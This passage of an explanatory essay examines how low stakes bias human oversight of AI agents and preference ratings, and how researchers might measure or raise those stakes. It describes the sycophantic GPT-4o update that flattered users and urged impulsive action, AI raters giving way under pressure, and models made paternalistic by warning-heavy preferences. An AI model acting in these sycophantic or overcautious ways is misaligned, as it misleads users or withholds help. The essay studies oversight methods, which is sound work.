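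In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026), participants described two risky dilemmas from their own lives and then chose between two AI responses to each. One participant was thinking of paying to train for a new career, at some risk to himself and his wife. He had far more reason to want good advice than a stranger would, but nothing depended on which response he said he preferred. No strangers rated the same responses, so we also can't tell whether his personal interest affected his choice.

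### Would real users be better raters?

Users' ratings may not solve the problem of low stakes, even though users ask their own questions and live with the answers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

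The update had introduced a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI had reason to use the ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings were probably not the only cause, since OpenAI's early assessment was that several of the changes may have contributed.

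OpenAI tested the GPT‑4o update on a small group of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

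Users may have a lot at stake when they ask a question but almost nothing at stake when they rate the answer. Someone who asks whether to confront their manager and is warmly encouraged to do so may press the thumbs-up immediately and lose their job a week later. The consequences arrive too late to affect the rating, as they did for the shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, and few people would go back to change it.

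Because a thumbs-up rates only one answer, it also lacks the main advantage of a comparison, in which a rater's leniency applies to both answers and cancels out. If users approve of 90% of answers in casual chats and 60% of answers about tax, the gap may exist only because people are less critical when chatting. A developer who treated every thumbs-up as equal could inadvertently train the model to discuss tax in a more casual style.

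AI raters have nothing at stake either, and they may be even more willing to please. Wu asked fifteen models, most of them now old, to choose between two answers, then pressed them to change their choice. Among the thirteen models with clean results, the median model gave way 91% of the time. But AI raters are not necessarily worse than people at choosing answers. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the more helpful plan slightly more often than the participants did, though it was right less than 60% of the time.

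### When low-stakes preferences are the right ones

People use chatbots for many low-stakes tasks. Someone who wants a limerick for a colleague's birthday has about as much at stake as a rater, and probably likes the same things. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. A rater's quick reaction may be the best available evidence for such questions, because the user will also react quickly.

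Raising the stakes could even make this data worse. Raters who feared blame for a harmful answer might prefer responses full of warnings, and a model trained on those preferences would be tiresome to use for harmless tasks like writing a limerick. Balepur and colleagues criticize preference data but accept that users' preferences matter. They warn that a model trained only on what helps people could become paternalistic.

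But the same model also answers serious questions. Suppose that a dull answer makes a casual user 1 unit worse off, that a wrong answer makes a user with a serious problem 100 units worse off, and that the model cannot tell the two users apart. By the rule used for the overseer's threshold, the model should give the correct, dull answer if more than 1 user in 101 has a serious problem. Even then, raters who perfectly reflected the typical casual user would train it to give the more enjoyable answer.

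A question often indicates how much is at stake, and a reward model scores each answer together with its prompt. It could therefore learn to give more weight to fluency in limericks and to correctness in medical advice, if raters had weighed them that way. This means low-stakes preferences are most likely to mislead where the question matters a lot to the user but very little to the rater. The question doesn't always reveal the stakes, though, because an idly curious user and one about to act on the answer may ask the same thing.

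People can also start using a model differently after developers have collected their preference data. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Preferences that suited the product when they were collected may no longer suit it as people ask more serious questions.

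## How can the effect of stakes be measured and reduced?

A company that tests its overseers or collects preferences with nothing at stake can try to make the judgments matter more, or it can measure how much difference the stakes make. Economists have tried many ways to do both with shoppers and survey respondents. These methods have been tried much less with people who oversee AI systems, so most of what follows extrapolates from the economists' evidence.

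### Paying for some of the decisions

Paying for every decision is expensive, so experimenters often pay for only one decision, drawn at random, as Holt and Laury did with their lotteries, or pay only a few randomly chosen participants. Someone who doesn't know which decision will count should treat each one as if it will.

If only a few randomly drawn decisions count toward payment, the expected costs of misses and false alarms shrink equally, so an overseer has no reason to change their threshold. They do have less reason to make an effort. If 1 decision in 10 counts, the expected benefit of opening a script falls by nine-tenths, but opening it takes just as long. Making the payments ten times larger would restore the incentive, provided that people respond to the average payoff.

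Paying a few participants at random often seems to work as well as paying everyone. *Shall we pay all?* found that people in a dictator game behaved very similarly under the two methods, but made far fewer selfish choices when payment was hypothetical. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a comparison of online bids in which paying 1 person in 10, or even 1 in 100, made no difference. But in their own £5 game, people gave away 31% of the money when payment was certain, 42% when it had a 1 in 10 chance and 41% when it was hypothetical. A 1 in 10 chance of £5 is worth 50 pence on average, which is perhaps too little to feel real. A researcher who uses random payment in an oversight test would be wise to pay one group for certain, as a check.

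Some people don't want to be paid. *Leaving Money on the Table* offered survey participants a 1 in 20 chance of a $100 gift card, a guaranteed card with the same average value, or nothing. Almost 20% refused payment, and more than twice as many chose the lottery as the guaranteed card. Small payments can also worsen performance. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, describes an experiment in which people paid a small amount for solving IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing.

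He also reports that in the Allais paradox, large imaginary stakes predicted behaviour at large real stakes better than small real ones did. In Holt and Laury's lotteries, the two predicted it about equally badly. So an oversight test with 20 cents at stake isn't obviously more realistic than one with an imaginary million.

Researchers could also put something other than money at risk. For example, a tester could spend two hours building a small program, knowing that the agent has real access to the files. Approving the wrong command would destroy the tester's own work. Losing that work is more like losing a database than losing 20 cents is, although no customer suffers.

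### Telling people that their answers count

When real consequences are impossible, survey researchers try to change how people answer. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani and colleagues, covers 56 tests of ten such methods. The table gives results for six of the methods, mostly from studies of what people say they would pay.

| Method | What the researchers do | Results |
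|---|---|---|
| Warning, known as "cheap talk" | Explain hypothetical bias and ask people to answer as if the choice were real | Of eight studies of the warning alone, five clear successes and three mixed results |
| Certainty adjustment | Ask how sure people are and correct for unsure answers | Largely removed a threefold overstatement in one study; can widen the gap if done badly |
| Consequentiality statement | Say that the answers may influence a real decision | Raises belief that answers count; mixed effects on the answers |
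| Time to think | Let people answer the next day | Cut stated values by about 40% in one study; moved answers further from real behaviour in another |
| Asking about others | Ask what other people would choose | Values as low as 60% of those from direct questions |
| Oath | Ask people to swear to answer honestly | No clear change in three of five studies |

These results are weaker than they look. In about half of the tests, the researchers had no real choices to compare with, so they assumed that people overstate what they would pay and counted any fall in that amount as a success. All three cheap-talk studies that lacked real choices succeeded by this standard. Of the five that had real choices, two succeeded and three had mixed results. In one of those three, people who heard the warning were more sensitive to price than people who were really paying.

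Researchers studying oversight often don't know the direction of the bias. Telling testers that people approve too readily in tests would probably make them refuse more often, whether or not the claim was true. It would raise their threshold for approval without helping them recognise a bad command. One study in the review also found that the effect of a warning faded over repeated choices, which is a serious drawback if a session contains a hundred permission prompts.

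One advantage of telling people that their answers count is that it can be true. In a study of tree planting, stated values matched real payments only among people who believed that their answers had more than a weak chance of influencing policy. But answers also depend on the consequences people expect. In a study of renewable energy, people were willing to pay more if they believed more strongly that their answers would affect policy, and less if they believed more strongly that they would have to pay. A tester who hears only that refusals will make the product safer may refuse too much, so a fair statement would also mention the harm done by false alarms.

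Certainty ratings can also make sensitivity measurable when an overseer never refuses anything. In the worked example, a developer in a low-stakes test might approve all 200 commands, so the analyst couldn't calculate sensitivity from the decisions alone. If the developer also rated how suspicious each command looked from 0 to 10, the analyst could calculate it from the catch and false-alarm rates at every possible cut-off. The ratings can't make up for missing effort, though, because someone who hasn't opened the script has little to base a rating on.

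None of this works if people misunderstand or disbelieve the instructions. Inattention alone does not explain the misreading of "hypothetical" that Brañas-Garza and colleagues found, since 295 of the 299 participants passed an attention check. Even among those told plainly that the money was not real, about 30% thought there was some chance of payment. The wording also changed how much of the £5 people gave away, from an average of £1.64 when told the payment was hypothetical to £2.03 when told the money wasn't real. If an oversight study worded the instructions differently for its two groups, researchers could mistake such a difference for an effect of stakes.

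### Planting test cases in live work

Airport security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that inserts a recorded image of a weapon or other threat into the image of a real bag. After each decision on such a bag, the software shows the officer whether they found the threat and records the result. The officer is doing real work and can't safely assume that a threat is fake, so this method avoids the main weakness of a sandbox.

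Projection should improve detection, because people miss more targets when targets are rare and because officers would otherwise get almost no feedback. Researchers cannot tell from airport records how large the improvement is, since an airport where every officer sees planted threats has no comparison group. The records do measure detection during ordinary shifts, so researchers can use them to study how officers' performance changes over time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about this, although the EU lets officers inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time.

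The method can fail if officers learn to recognise the tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that a projected threat may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, lie at an angle among neatly packed items, float in the air or look unnaturally distorted. An officer who has learned these signs could score well and still miss a real bomb. A small collection of images causes a similar problem, because officers may remember the images.

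Individual scores are also imprecise. An officer who finds 24 of 30 planted threats has a detection rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. As with any detection rate, the airport also needs to count false alarms.

A company could use the same method with coding agents. It could do this safely by changing only the command on display, as Anthropic did in its tester study. In live work, the planted command would have to fit the project. One that deleted a database the developer had never heard of would stand out. To check whether planted commands are realistic, the company could mix them with real dangerous ones from its records and ask experienced developers to tell them apart.

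Planting faulty commands also changes the behavior being measured. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is faulty and the company plants ten more. Dangerous-looking commands would be 11 times as common, but missing a planted one harms nobody, so a developer who cared only about real damage would have no reason to change their threshold. In practice, planting would probably make developers more careful because a miss brings an unwelcome message, much as Uber's chime gave drivers an immediate reason to look up. That would improve safety, but the company would be measuring how developers behave with planting, and would have to continue it to keep the benefit.

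### Varying the stakes on purpose

To test whether stakes change the effect of an aid, such as a warning on dangerous commands, researchers need the four-group experiment that Fitzgerald's equation requires. They would randomly assign developers to real or hypothetical stakes, and to a screen with or without the warning. Developers with real stakes might start with $100 and lose $50 for each miss and 50 cents for each false alarm, the same ratio as in the live system of the worked example. The others would see the same amounts but be told plainly that no money would change hands. Everything else, including the share of faulty commands, would be the same.

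The invented results below show why the researchers should record false alarms as well as catches.

| Group | Faulty commands caught | Sound commands refused | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes, no warning | 50% | 7% | 1.5 |
| Real stakes, warning | 69% | 16% | 1.5 |
| Hypothetical stakes, no warning | 31% | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| Hypothetical stakes, warning | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 |

The warning raised the catch rate by 19 points at both levels of stakes, but for different reasons. It helped developers with hypothetical stakes tell which commands to refuse, whereas developers with real money at stake refused more commands of every kind. A researcher who counted only catches would miss this difference. A company that relied on results from the hypothetical groups would expect the warning to improve its developers' judgment, when it would instead lead them to interrupt work more often.

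Such an experiment needs many people. Let N be the total number of participants and σ the standard deviation of their results within a group. The average effect of the warning compares one half of the participants with the other half, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction, or the amount by which the stakes change that effect, combines four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is

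√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the warning's average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction half the size of the average effect therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself.

Suppose each developer sees one faulty command and about half refuse it, so the standard deviation σ is 0.5. The true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

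| What the study should detect | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of the warning of 20 points | 196 |
| An interaction of 20 points | 784 |
| An interaction of 10 points | 3,136 |

Even with 1,053 participants, as in Anthropic's tester study, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 17 points or larger. Showing each developer several faulty commands would reduce the number of developers needed, but ten answers from one developer would provide less information than one answer from each of ten developers, because one person's answers tend to be similar. This approach would also make faults more common than they are at work.

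Fitzgerald accepts that nobody can test every intervention in this way, and he warns that failing to find a significant interaction doesn't show that the interaction is negligible. A sensible compromise is to use cheap hypothetical tests to discard aids that do nothing or make things worse, and save the large experiments for aids whose benefit must be large enough to justify their cost. This fits with Gneezy's expectation that real payment changes the size of an effect more often than its direction.

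Combining a small amount of real data with a larger hypothetical study may also help. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* develops a method that allows hypothetical bias to differ between people who receive an intervention and people who don't. The review by Haghani and colleagues lists 11 studies that pooled real and hypothetical choices, and it counts all of them as successes. But the real choices were used both to make the estimates and to judge them, which makes this result less impressive. For oversight, a company's logs could supply real decisions, but they leave out faults that nobody noticed, a gap that planted commands would fill.

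### Raising the stakes for preference data

Developers who want raters to care more about the answers could ask them to bring their own problems. Transport researchers do something similar when they base survey questions on a journey the respondent really makes. In one study of commuters, ordinary hypothetical questions underestimated how much people would pay to save time, while questions based on their own journeys gave results statistically indistinguishable from their real choices. In another study, the method lowered the estimates, which made the bias worse if the ordinary estimates were already too low, as researchers often assume.

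Researchers have tried this with AI in the study where participants described risky dilemmas from their own lives, but no group of strangers rated the same answers for comparison. Adding one would be cheap. Even with a larger budget, though, people may not want to share a medical or legal problem with a data vendor, and few will have a serious problem on the day they start work.

Raters could also judge an answer after acting on it. Liang and colleagues tried this in their simulated shop, where ratings given after the outcome exposed the misleading chatbot. Real users who returned to give a second rating might be the angriest or the most grateful. Luck would also affect the ratings, since one user in five would have reason to mark down good advice that works 80% of the time. Because a person can usually follow only one answer, a developer comparing two would have to assign them at random,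 as Balepur and colleagues did with their plans.

The simplest option is to record the stakes with each label, though nobody seems to have tried it. Raters would note how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, what the reader might do with it and how much harm an error could cause. Developers could then give serious cases more weight in training, or check whether a reward model makes more mistakes on them. The notes would not make raters care more about correctness, so giving serious cases more weight could amplify bad judgments. The notes may be most useful for deciding which comparisons to send to an expert.

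### Deceiving people about danger

To make people believe in a serious danger without exposing them to it, a study has to mislead them to some degree, as the experiments with the mice and the smoke did. Disciplines disagree about whether this is acceptable. Experimental economists forbid lying to participants, and the journal *Experimental Economics* doesn't consider papers that involve deception. Psychologists allow deception under certain conditions. According to Gneezy, the American Psychological Association requires that there be no feasible and effective alternative, that researchers explain the deception by the end of data collection, and that participants be able to withdraw their data.

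Economists object to deceiving participants partly because lying is wrong and partly because it spoils later research. Jamison, Karlan and Schechter tested the second objection by deceiving some participants, telling them afterwards and inviting them back. Deceived participants were significantly less likely to return, and many of those who did behaved differently. A review by Ortmann and Hertwig found that people who have been deceived become suspicious, but found little evidence that a laboratory's reputation for deception affects people who haven't been deceived themselves.

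Suspicion would do more damage in oversight than in a dictator game. A developer who has once panicked over a fake deletion may take the next real one for another test. The harm then falls on customers whose records disappear and who never agreed to take part in a study. Researchers who deceive overseers about danger should weigh that risk as well as the fright itself, which a later explanation does not undo. The opposite lie, telling testers that a live system is a sandbox, is much harder to defend, because a careless approval would cause real harm.

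Gneezy would keep the strict rule against deception in economics laboratories but weigh its harms against its benefits online, where participants already encounter deception in studies from other fields. He suggests that online researchers could still avoid false statements but allow milder deception, such as leaving something out.

Many oversight studies could work with less than that. Eckel and Wilson told participants in a game that some of their opponents were real and others simulated, and paid them only for playing a real one. An employer could tell developers that some of the dangerous commands they see will be planted, without saying which, and ask for their consent in advance. This worked with the planted mammograms, which the radiologists had agreed to beforehand. The developers may take each dangerous command a little less seriously, but they can't safely ignore any of them, because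 any one could be real.
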